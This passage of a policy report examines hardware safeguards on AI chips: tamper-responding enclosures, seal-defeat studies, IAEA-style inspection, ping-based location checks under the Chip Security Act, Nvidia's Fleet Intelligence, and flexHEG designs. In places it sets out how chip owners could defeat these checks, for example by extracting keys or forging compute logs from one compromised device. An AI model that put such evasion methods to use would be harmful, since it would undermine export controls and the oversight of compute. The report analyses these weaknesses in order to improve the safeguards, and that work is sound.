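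A graded response can prevent some of these losses. The card described in Weingart (1999), *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*, has two limits for its supply voltage. The card only resets if the voltage leaves the normal operating range, and it treats the voltage as tampering only if it is extreme enough to cause damage. The card also warns its owner of a low battery before the battery fails.

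The device needs batteries because an attacker could otherwise unplug it and work on it while the sensors were off. If each battery lasted five years, the same data centre would have to replace 20,000 a year, about 80 every working day. The sensors must stay powered during each replacement, and the accelerators in storage need new batteries too.

Newer designs try to avoid the battery. In B-TREPID, from 2018, the enclosure is a foil whose tiny manufacturing variations determine the key. The device measures the foil and derives the key each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key while the power is off. Drilling through the foil changes the measurements, and the device can no longer derive the key. The measurements also shift a little with temperature and age, so the design has to tolerate small changes, and an attacker will look for a way to stay within that tolerance.

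Another approach, published in 2022, senses tampering by radio. A transmitter inside a metal case sends signals, and a receiver records how they reflect off the contents. Inserting a probe changes the reflections. This could suit a server better than a foil wrapping because air can still flow through the case. However, moving fans and temperature changes also affect the signal, and the system needs power to keep monitoring.

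*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-responding enclosure for AI chips that erases the chip's keys and, optionally, disables the chip. Whether data centres accept such a design will probably depend on cooling and false alarms. The 4758's record suggests that the barrier itself can be made strong enough to resist attack by a good university laboratory.

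### How well seals work

A tamper-evident seal is much cheaper than an enclosure that erases keys. An attacker who opens a seal has defeated it only if they then restore or replace it so that the inspection doesn't detect the change.

The most extensive public tests of seals come from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reports that his team studied 244 types of seal in detail and defeated every one, including 46 that were in use for nuclear safeguards. The team took a median of 12 minutes to think of a successful attack, though learning to do it well often took much longer. After practice, one person needed a median of 43 seconds and $5 worth of tools and supplies, and repeating the attack on another seal of the same type typically cost less than 10 cents.

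More expensive seals offered almost no extra protection, with each additional dollar adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat them. Electronic seals did little better than mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged. An earlier study by Johnston and Garcia, on protecting computers, also found that quick, cheap methods could defeat all 94 seals it examined.

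These results depend on what the team counted as a success. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, says that rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals confirmed only 7 per cent of the 393 attacks. For another 34 per cent, the team had nobody to test against and relied on its own judgement. The median of 43 seconds might therefore be too low, but it is so far below what a secure seal would need that better tests are unlikely to close the gap.

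Johnston argues that a modest seal used carefully can be better than a sophisticated one used badly. About 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, many of which changed how people installed or checked the seal instead of the seal itself. Most inspectors, for example, had no genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking. A regulator with a limited budget should probably spend more on training inspectors and showing them samples of successful attacks than on expensive seals.

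He also proposed a different type of seal, which holds a secret and erases it when somebody opens the container. The inspector knows the secret and checks that it is still there. An intruder has no mark to repair and can't make a convincing replacement without knowing the secret. A random guess at a two-byte secret would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. Headquarters can also use the method to catch inspectors who skip the check, because they can report the right value only if they have looked.

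Such a seal on an AI server would be a small tamper-responding device, and would also need power and good sensors. But a false alarm would lead to an extra inspection instead of the loss of an accelerator.

### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals so that its inspectors don't have to remeasure the same nuclear material on every visit. If the seal on a container is intact, they can rely on their earlier measurement. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. It also seals the cameras and other equipment it leaves at a site, according to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*.

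The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified 27,900 seals in 2021. Its traditional metal seal dates from the 1960s, and the agency wanted a replacement that inspectors could check on site. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and each one has its own etched pattern. Another type contains a bundle of optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. Shining a light through the bundle produces a pattern that inspectors can compare with a photograph taken at installation. The IAEA typically uses these fibre seals together with metal ones, so an intruder would have to defeat both.

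Cameras help because the intruder has to stand in front of the seal, even if only for 43 seconds. Inspectors can read some of the agency's electronic seals remotely, and these seals are linked to video surveillance. The agency's newer cameras have tamper-indicating housings and long-lasting batteries, so cutting the power does not immediately stop the recording. Georgia Tech explains that inspectors can also arrive unannounced, which gives an owner less time to repair a seal or put equipment back.

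The same combination could work for accelerators. Inspectors could count the chips in a rack, seal the rack and point a camera at it. With 72 accelerators to a rack, a data centre with 100,000 would need about 1,400 seals, which is far more manageable than sealing every chip. However, nuclear material can stay in a sealed container for years, while technicians may need to open a rack at any time to replace a broken part. Each repair would require a new seal and a check of what went in and out, so a large site might need a permanent on-site inspector.

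A seal on a rack mainly supports claims about location and identity, by giving inspectors evidence that the chips they counted are still in the rack. It does not show what software is inside, and the owner could still change firmware over the network.

### How many devices to inspect

The earlier calculation for sampling server boards assumed that a laboratory would recognise any altered board it examined. The Los Alamos results suggest that an ordinary inspection will miss some. If a fraction f of the devices has been altered, and an inspection catches an altered device with probability p, the chance of finding at least one in n random inspections becomes

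1 − (1 − fp)^n

If the owner has altered 1 per cent of a large number of devices, perfect inspections of 300 devices have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. If inspectors miss half of the altered devices they examine, the chance falls to about 78 per cent, and they would need to inspect 598 devices, about twice as many, to get back to 95 per cent. The regulator can therefore compare the cost of more visits with that of better training.

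That comparison assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success. But the owner will probably use the same method on every device, and inspectors may not know how to recognise it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they know, and those who know never miss it, 300 inspections have only about a 48 per cent chance of catching the owner, and more inspections can't raise this above 50 per cent. Using two unrelated kinds of inspection, such as checking seals and dissecting a few devices in a laboratory, would help more than a thousand extra inspections of the same kind.

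Inspectors will also flag some devices that have not been tampered with. If they wrongly flag 1 per cent of these, the 598 inspections would produce about six false alarms and three real detections. The regulator needs a second, more careful test before accusing anyone, and a rule that stops the owner from removing a suspect device in the meantime.

Sampling works badly when the owner needs to alter only a few devices. Someone who wants to copy one signing key might open ten accelerators out of 100,000. Even with perfect inspections, checking 300 accelerators would have about a 3 per cent chance of including any of the ten, and a 95 per cent chance would take roughly 26,000 checks. Signing keys therefore need tamper response. Sampling is well suited to catching the removal of a limit from a whole cluster, because that means altering a large share of its devices.

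### When evidence is enough

Tamper evidence can deter an owner if inspectors will be able to return and a violation will cost the owner more than it gains. If cheating is worth G, being caught costs L and the chance of being caught is P, an owner who cares only about money will comply when

P × L > G

A cloud company that depends on buying the next generation of accelerators has a lot to lose if it is caught tampering. At a 78 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be only about 1.3 times the gain from tampering to deter it. The regulator also has to be willing to impose the penalty, and a government may hesitate to punish an important ally or a company that employs many of its voters.

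Seals don't deter smugglers who keep chips in undeclared buildings. They also don't deter a state that has decided to leave an agreement, since it can cut every seal in a day and keep the accelerators. The other parties would at least learn of the breach from the broken seals, which is useful if they can respond before the state gains much from the chips. Petrie and colleagues also mention terrorist groups that don't care about punishment and powerful states that can withstand it.

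Against such owners, tamper response has to stop the accelerator from computing. Erasing a signing key, as the 4758 does, only stops the reports, which the owner no longer wants to send anyway. The response would have to erase something the accelerator needs to run, such as the key that decrypts its firmware. This works only if the owner has no unencrypted copy of the firmware.

Evidence of tampering can also come too late, even when the owner fears punishment. If inspectors come once a year and a training run takes three months, the owner could finish the run and copy the model elsewhere before anyone sees the broken seal. More frequent visits or a live camera would shorten the delay, but once the model has been copied, confiscating the accelerators would not recover it.

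## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Inspectors cannot visit every data centre often enough to keep track of exported chips. A cheaper way to check a chip's location is to send it a message over the internet and time the reply. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would approve this as one of several ways to track exported AI chips.

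### How timing limits distance

The check needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

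d ≤ 200 × T / 2

where T is the round trip in milliseconds and d is the distance in kilometres. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because routers and the signing itself use up some of the time.

Suppose an owner declares that some accelerators are in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a reply within 10 milliseconds. The nearest Chinese cities are almost 2,000 km away, too far for a reply to arrive in that time, so the chip that replied is not in any of them. It might still be in Malaysia or Indonesia. Landmarks in other countries can narrow down the location, because each reply time limits how far the chip can be from that landmark.

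To pass the check, an owner who has moved the chip to Shenzhen would need its reply to arrive sooner than a signal can make the journey. Delaying the reply doesn't help, because that only makes the chip look as if it could be farther away. A relay in Singapore doesn't help either, because the message still has to reach the chip and return. Satellite positioning is easier to fool because the owner can feed the receiver false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

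The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to ordinary glass fibre. Radio links and some newer hollow fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with such a private link could be nearly 1,500 km away and still reply within 10 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed, and a reply within that time would still rule out China in this example.

Regulators can also make the estimate more precise by having landmarks ping one another to learn what delay is normal for each distance. One proposed method sets the limit so that about 95 per cent of these test measurements fall within it. The resulting circle is smaller, but it is a statistical estimate instead of a physical limit, and an owner with an unusually direct line might evade it.

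Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small timing errors matter. The method can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but it can't reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city or just across a border from each other.

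A slow reply does not show that a chip was smuggled, because network congestion can also delay it. Congestion only adds time, so the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. A firewall may block the landmark's messages altogether until the owner changes its settings. A missing reply could also mean that the chip is in China, in a warehouse or broken, so someone has to investigate.

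### Locating the key

Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time in a location check sets a maximum distance to the device holding the key, which may not be the chip. Only the root of trust connects the reply to a particular chip, so if the owner has extracted the key, a laptop in Singapore can answer for an accelerator in Shenzhen. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel servers, but nobody has published a way to extract the key fused into an Nvidia GPU.

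The landmark also has to measure the delay itself. If a program on the owner's server measures it and passes the result to the chip for signing, the owner can change the number before the chip signs it, and the signature would still be valid.

Signing delays the chip's reply, which can make the location estimate much less precise. If a chip needs 20 milliseconds to produce a signature, this adds 2,000 km to the limit on its distance from the landmark. The regulator can subtract the signing time only if she is sure that the owner cannot shorten it. Cryptographers avoid this problem by having the landmark time a simpler reply, which the chip can produce almost instantly from a secret it has agreed with the landmark. The chip does the slow signing before or after the timed exchange. This method also depends on the chip's security, because the owner's server must not learn the secret.

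### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature that customers could choose to install as a software update. The feature used the GPU's confidential-computing functions and estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia described the product as a service for monitoring the health and inventory of a customer's GPUs.

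Nvidia called the service Fleet Intelligence. An open-source program on the customer's server reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the service could identify which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates the service's general release to May 2026.

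On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will support audits by the US Commerce Department, and that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia does not charge for the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

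Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but no outsider has checked this number. It is less than a quarter of the estimate for chips smuggled into China in two years. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* likewise found no penalties or enforcement procedure.

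It is also unclear how well the tool would work against a dishonest owner. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), relaying a report in The Register, explains that the software gathers data such as power use, temperature and network delay, all signed with the GPU's built-in credentials. The owner could falsify the delay if their own server measures it, so the check is much stronger if Nvidia's servers time the replies. Nvidia had not described the exact method when it announced the requirement.

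The signed reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence also runs on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but without signed reports, even though an H100 can sign attestation reports in confidential mode. For Hopper chips, the regulator would rely on software that the owner controls.

These limitations matter most if a neocloud is secretly working with smugglers. Even so, the requirement could catch careless operators, and a company that hopes to buy more GPUs from Nvidia has a reason to comply.

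Repeated checks also have an advantage over a single count, because a count is evidence of where chips were on one day, while a landmark could ping them every day afterwards. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed an earlier claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to have counted every chip held by Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. She said some of the chips were reportedly turning up in China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

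### Comparing pings with inspections

The most detailed comparison of ways to locate chips is a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), written by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It covers inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory management software, and several ways for a chip to report its position. Feldgoise described the study in an interview with Tavenner.

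The CSET team wanted a location check to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all failed the security criterion, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how much the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is little compared with the price of the chips.

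The simulations are good evidence that pings are the better first check, but can't show how often pings would catch smugglers who have learned to defeat them. If someone found a cheap way to copy the keys from one model of GPU, pings could stop working for that model everywhere at once, though an inspector could still count the chips. Feldgoise acknowledged that pings have serious limitations and recommended supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

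A check can be worthwhile even if some smugglers get past it, because evasion costs money, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues. A smuggler who has to use a laboratory to open every GPU will probably move fewer of them than one who only has to change a shipping label.

### What the Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In the Senate version published by the U.S. Congress, the Commerce Department had 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. It allowed more time and a wider choice of methods:

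- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic "attestations" that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company that keeps secure control of them or from another organisation the Commerce Secretary considers reliable
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

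In the Act, an "attestation" is a company's statement about its own chips, not a statement signed by a device. An American cloud company could therefore comply without any chip signing anything, if the Commerce Department allowed it. The department could vary the requirements by region and company.

The audits are also weaker than they could be. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger with no legal training, notes that an earlier version of the bill called for "periodic" inspections but not for random or short-notice ones. The June text uses the same word. An owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips to fill empty racks, so the Commerce Department should require surprise visits in its detailed rules.

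The department would have 210 days after the Act became law to report to Congress on the methods it planned to use, 270 days to propose rules, and one year to put them into force. The rules would cover AI chips and computers designed for data centres and exported to or moved within a foreign country. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. The Secretary could also keep a register of exported chips, listing each chip's location and current user. Landmarks could then be used to check those declared locations.

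The June text does not require tampering to be reported. It says the final rule "may include" a duty to tell the Commerce Department when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence that someone tried to disable or deceive the mechanism. The 2025 bill required companies to report suspected diversions. Making this optional seems a mistake, since a failed check is useful only if someone hears about it and investigates.

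A second stage would begin within two years. The department would have to assess possible improvements, and repeat the assessment every year for three years. Each assessment would have to estimate the cost of tampering with the chips, or bypassing their protections, at scale. Estimating the cost at scale is right, because a class break would do far more damage than a laboratory attack on one chip. But the first estimate would be due a year after the first rules came into force, so companies might depend on a method before anyone had worked out how cheaply a smuggler could defeat it.

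The Act also may not be read as directing the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), anything else that may hinder the chip's functions, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These limits make the Act easier for chip makers to accept, but location checks would have to use whatever root of trust a chip already has. If that root of trust proved too weak, the department could ask for better firmware but could not use the Act to demand a better chip for the purpose.

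The Act was close to passing but not yet law on 4 December 2026. Maggie Eastland, a journalist, reported that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the Act had had "minimal changes", but the final text had not come out. She expected it to direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the choice of methods in the June version. The details that matter most for security, such as whether reports of tampering are compulsory, could still differ in the final text.

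### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially infeasible. It had earlier joined an industry letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

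Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could certainly meet the requirements, but had never put this in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia did not confirm his account. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) writes that developers have demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100s.

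Nvidia further weakened the industry's argument when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some of its own customers. It is now hard to claim that a chip maker can't build a location check. But a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show that the check would withstand a hostile one, so it is still fair to call it "untested" in that respect. The Commerce Department could settle that question by hiring a team to attack the system.

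Another objection is that location is the wrong thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. A Chinese company can indeed rent chips in Malaysia without moving any of them. The US government has begun to address remote access separately, through rules that took effect in November 2026. Location checks would still make it harder to take the chips to China, where American officials have no way to inspect them.

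Nvidia has also questioned whether the problem is big enough to need a remedy. In October 2026 it said that the known diversion of controlled products was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. The known cases are only a minimum, though, because smugglers hide what they ship. This also makes the estimate of 450,000 chips uncertain, but the quantity is large if the estimate is even roughly right.

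### The fear of new vulnerabilities

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* states its main objection in its title. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that putting the Act in the defence bill is inhibiting debate about it.

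This worry is reasonable because servers' management controllers, which also provide remote access for a legitimate purpose, have security flaws. A tracking program installed in every foreign data centre could create a similar problem. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would also be interested in the register of locations.

The risk a location check adds depends on what it can do. A chip that only signs random numbers for a landmark needs very little new code, and the landmark doesn't need permission to change anything. A program that reads dozens of measurements and sends them to a cloud service is more exposed, and one that also accepts commands or installs updates is riskier still. Nvidia's description of its tool places it in the middle group, since it only reads data, and outsiders can examine the code that runs on the server.

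TRT World reports that security specialists believe a location check need not compromise the chip or the customer's confidentiality. That is plausible for a simple ping. The June text would require the Commerce Department to consider whether later improvements might introduce new vulnerabilities, but only in the second stage. It would be better to do this for the first set of rules as well.

### The Clipper chip

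Critics compare the Act to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government announced in April 1993. The government wanted to offer the public strong encryption for telephone calls while still letting police listen with a warrant. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key.

When two people began an encrypted call, each chip sent the other a block of data for the police. The block identified the chip and contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could record the block, get the two halves of the chip's key from the agencies that held them, and decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving the block out or sending a fake one, the receiving chip would not work unless the block had a valid checksum.

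That checksum was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out that a random block would pass with probability

1 / 2^16 = 1 / 65,536

so an owner could have a chip test random blocks until it accepted one, which took less than an hour on average. The other person's chip would accept this block too. The two of them could then use the government's strong encryption, and police who intercepted the block would recover a useless key. By 1996 the programme was effectively dead. Few people had wanted to buy a telephone whose keys the government held, and privacy campaigners and many cryptographers had fought it from the start.

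The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that supports the Chip Security Act, rejects the comparison with Clipper. It argues that Clipper existed to let the government read private communications, whereas a location check does not decrypt anything. This is true of pings. A ping shows that a certain key is within a certain distance of a landmark, and nobody has to hold a copy of that key. Someone who broke into the landmark might learn where some chips are but could not read the models on them.

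The organisation also says the Act explicitly forbids backdoors like Clipper's. The June text is weaker, stating that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. It doesn't forbid a chip maker from adding such a feature voluntarily, and it leaves the government's other powers over exports unchanged.

Blaze's discovery is more relevant to location checks than the argument about privacy. He found a way for the chip's owner to keep the useful part of the device and disable the part that served the government, which is what a smuggler would want to do with an accelerator. The flaw he exploited is easy to avoid, since modern signatures are far too long to guess. But designers who use short replies to speed up the timing would have to ensure that an owner with a computer near the landmark could not guess them.

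Clipper also failed because customers had alternatives. Foreign buyers of AI chips have fewer, but they may have more in future. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would compare American chips with foreign ones each year. It could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and the department's other export powers could not solve the problem.

### Backdoors and kill switches

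China's main internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about whether location features could serve as backdoors into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied it. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, conceded that the Chip Security Act arose from legitimate security concerns but suggested that it might be an excessive use of state power. CGTN also claimed that American AI chips might already contain features for locking licences and monitoring use.

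According to Transformer, Nvidia treats fears about backdoors and fears about tracking as the same problem, because either could make foreign customers trust the company less. This makes commercial sense, but a location check and a kill switch are technically different. A chip can sign a reply to a landmark without giving the landmark any power to stop it, and it keeps working even if the reply shows that it is in China. The Act would help officials detect diverted chips, but they would still have to use ordinary law enforcement to respond.

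A Chinese buyer can't confirm from the outside that a chip has no undisclosed functions, but that was true before anyone proposed location checks. Nvidia signs the firmware that its GPUs run, so the company, or a government that could compel it, might already be able to issue an update that disables them. A buyer can decline updates but can't rule out something hidden in the firmware or circuits of a new chip. Removing the location check would not address either concern. Independent firmware review, inspection of sample chips, and a published description of everything the location check can read or change would help much more.

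Buyers also have reason to wonder whether stricter rules will follow. Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. Passing a location check could then become a condition for renewing the licence, in which case a chip that failed the check would stop working.

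## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and licence-based off-switches

A location check can reveal that a chip has moved, but it can't stop the chip from running or show what it has computed. A licence-based off-switch disables an accelerator unless it keeps receiving signed permission to run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a trusted processor that reports on the accelerator's work and can also block it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main reports on flexHEGs, published in April 2025. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not direct officials to require a kill switch, so a compulsory one would probably need another law or a treaty.

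### The parts of a flexHEG

Petrie and colleagues outline a design in which each accelerator shares a sealed case, the Secure Enclosure, with a small computer called the Guarantee Processor. If the case detects intrusion, it erases the secrets on both chips. The Guarantee Processor monitors what goes into and out of the accelerator and signs statements about it. It could certify, for example, that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or how the model works.

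An owner could use these statements voluntarily, to reassure a regulator or a rival. The processor's firmware could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Petrie and colleagues do not specify who would set the rules; it could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Their design keeps the circuits that respond to tampering separate from the Guarantee Processor, so that nobody can trigger those circuits remotely.

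All this depends on the Guarantee Processor seeing the accelerator's real work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore propose an Interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. The Guarantee Processor can also repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it checked 1 in every 192 blocks of work, and an owner falsified 1,000 blocks, the chance of catching at least one would be

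1 − (191/192)^1000 ≈ 99.5 per cent

as long as the owner couldn't predict which blocks it would check.

The Interlock can also encrypt data that leaves the enclosure. By Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate, encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own. Encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11 per cent.

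Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for the Interlock, because companies other than Nvidia can make network cards. But the 72 accelerators in an Nvidia NVL72 rack exchange data with each other over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. An Interlock there would monitor traffic between racks but not within them, so the enclosure might have to surround a whole rack.

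### One count, from measurement to certificate

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a developer wants to prove that a model stayed below the limit. Thousands of accelerators trained the model and exchanged results, so no single chip has a record of the total. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count the operations across all of them.

The developer first switches every accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory. Each Interlock then gives itself a new session number and starts a log with its own count at zero. It adds to this count as the accelerator works, using the chip's performance counters, the programs sent to the chip, or its power use. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches the whole log. The receiving Interlock copies any entries it doesn't have. If both logs have an entry for the same session s, it keeps the higher one:

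L(s) = max(L_own(s), L_received(s))

Adding up the log's entries gives the number of operations that could have contributed to the data. Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator avoids double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes. When the finished model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate based on the log.

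A developer might try to hide earlier training by saving a half-trained model, restarting the accelerators, and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the Interlocks record a hash of any data from outside, and an auditor has to confirm where the data came from. Alternatively, the system can delay the use of new data. With a three-month delay, a developer who restarted after every 10^26 operations would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

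A regulator who relies on the certificate has to trust:

- the count of operations inside each accelerator, which Petrie and Aarne assume the Interlock can obtain
- the Interlock's position as the only way in and out, with no hidden connection between clusters
- the Guarantee Processor's circuits, firmware and private key, and the enclosure that protects them
- whoever publishes the list of genuine devices' public keys, and whoever approves firmware updates
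- the auditors who vouch for outside data.

A single compromised device might defeat the count for a whole cluster. An owner who had extracted the keys from one Interlock could send the half-trained model to that device, restart all the others, and send the model back with a log showing hardly any work. The other Interlocks would accept the log because it came from a genuine device. Designers could add a check for accelerators that send out a huge model after almost no computing, but the owner could then choose a more plausible false number.

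### Updating the rules

A flexHEG's rules have to be changeable, but if one company or government can change them alone, everyone else has to trust that party. Nvidia alone could change its mining limiter, and it eventually dropped the limiter without announcing it. Petrie and Aarne propose that each device hold the public keys of n parties and install an update only if at least k of them have signed it.

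Any k parties can then change the rules, and any n − k + 1 can block a change by refusing to sign. With five governments and k = 3, any three can change a rule and any three can block a change. Raising k to 4 makes a hostile change harder, but two governments could then block an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne would set different thresholds for different updates, so that adjusting a number within an agreed range needs fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

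Owners could also decline updates they don't like, so the accelerator could require a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest firmware version it may run. If licences last three months, an owner can delay an update for up to three months.

Countries that buy the chips may worry that the rules will tighten later. Designers could reassure them by building in a minimum level of performance that no update can remove. But nobody could fix a security flaw in that permanent part without the owner's cooperation.

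### Software, firmware, retrofit or new chip

Software is the quickest option. In 2025 EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing systems that use the hardware keys in existing processors to sign a record of how a model was trained. An auditor could check the record, but the owner could train another model without the software and leave no record. The attacks on server memory make even the signed records doubtful if the owner has physical access.

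Firmware is harder to replace because the chip accepts only versions its maker has signed. It also runs inside the accelerator, where an owner can't easily interfere with its signals. But outsiders need the maker's help to write it, and auditors would have trouble checking how it behaves on a proprietary chip. An owner might also get past the signature check by fault injection, as Gaasedelen did with the Xbox One.

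Other companies could build retrofitted hardware, such as a new network card, with less help from Nvidia. But like Cisco's external monitor, retrofitted hardware is easier to separate from the processor it is supposed to control, so it needs a strong enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if flexHEGs prove easy to integrate, a project costing $10 million to $100 million could deploy them by retrofit or firmware update within two to four years.

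Building the Guarantee Processor into the accelerator gives the best security but takes longest. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add it to all leading designs. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. If they started at the beginning of 2027, it would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which is no longer possible with this version.

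*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. A limit on training would be incomplete during that time, because a developer could use unmonitored chips.

Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype. It measures power use in detail, which is a small part of the full design. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEGs as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

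### Three designs for an off-switch

An off-switch is easier to build than a full flexHEG because it doesn't need to detect what a chip is computing. O'Gara and colleagues cite a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain features of a chip. An off-switch used for export control would need much stronger protection, because an owner who defeated it would gain the use of the whole accelerator.

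*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version called offline licensing that might need only a firmware update. A licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second. The chip checks the signature, rejects any licence it has used before, and stops when the allowance runs out. The owner can receive the next licence by email and carry it to a chip with no internet connection.

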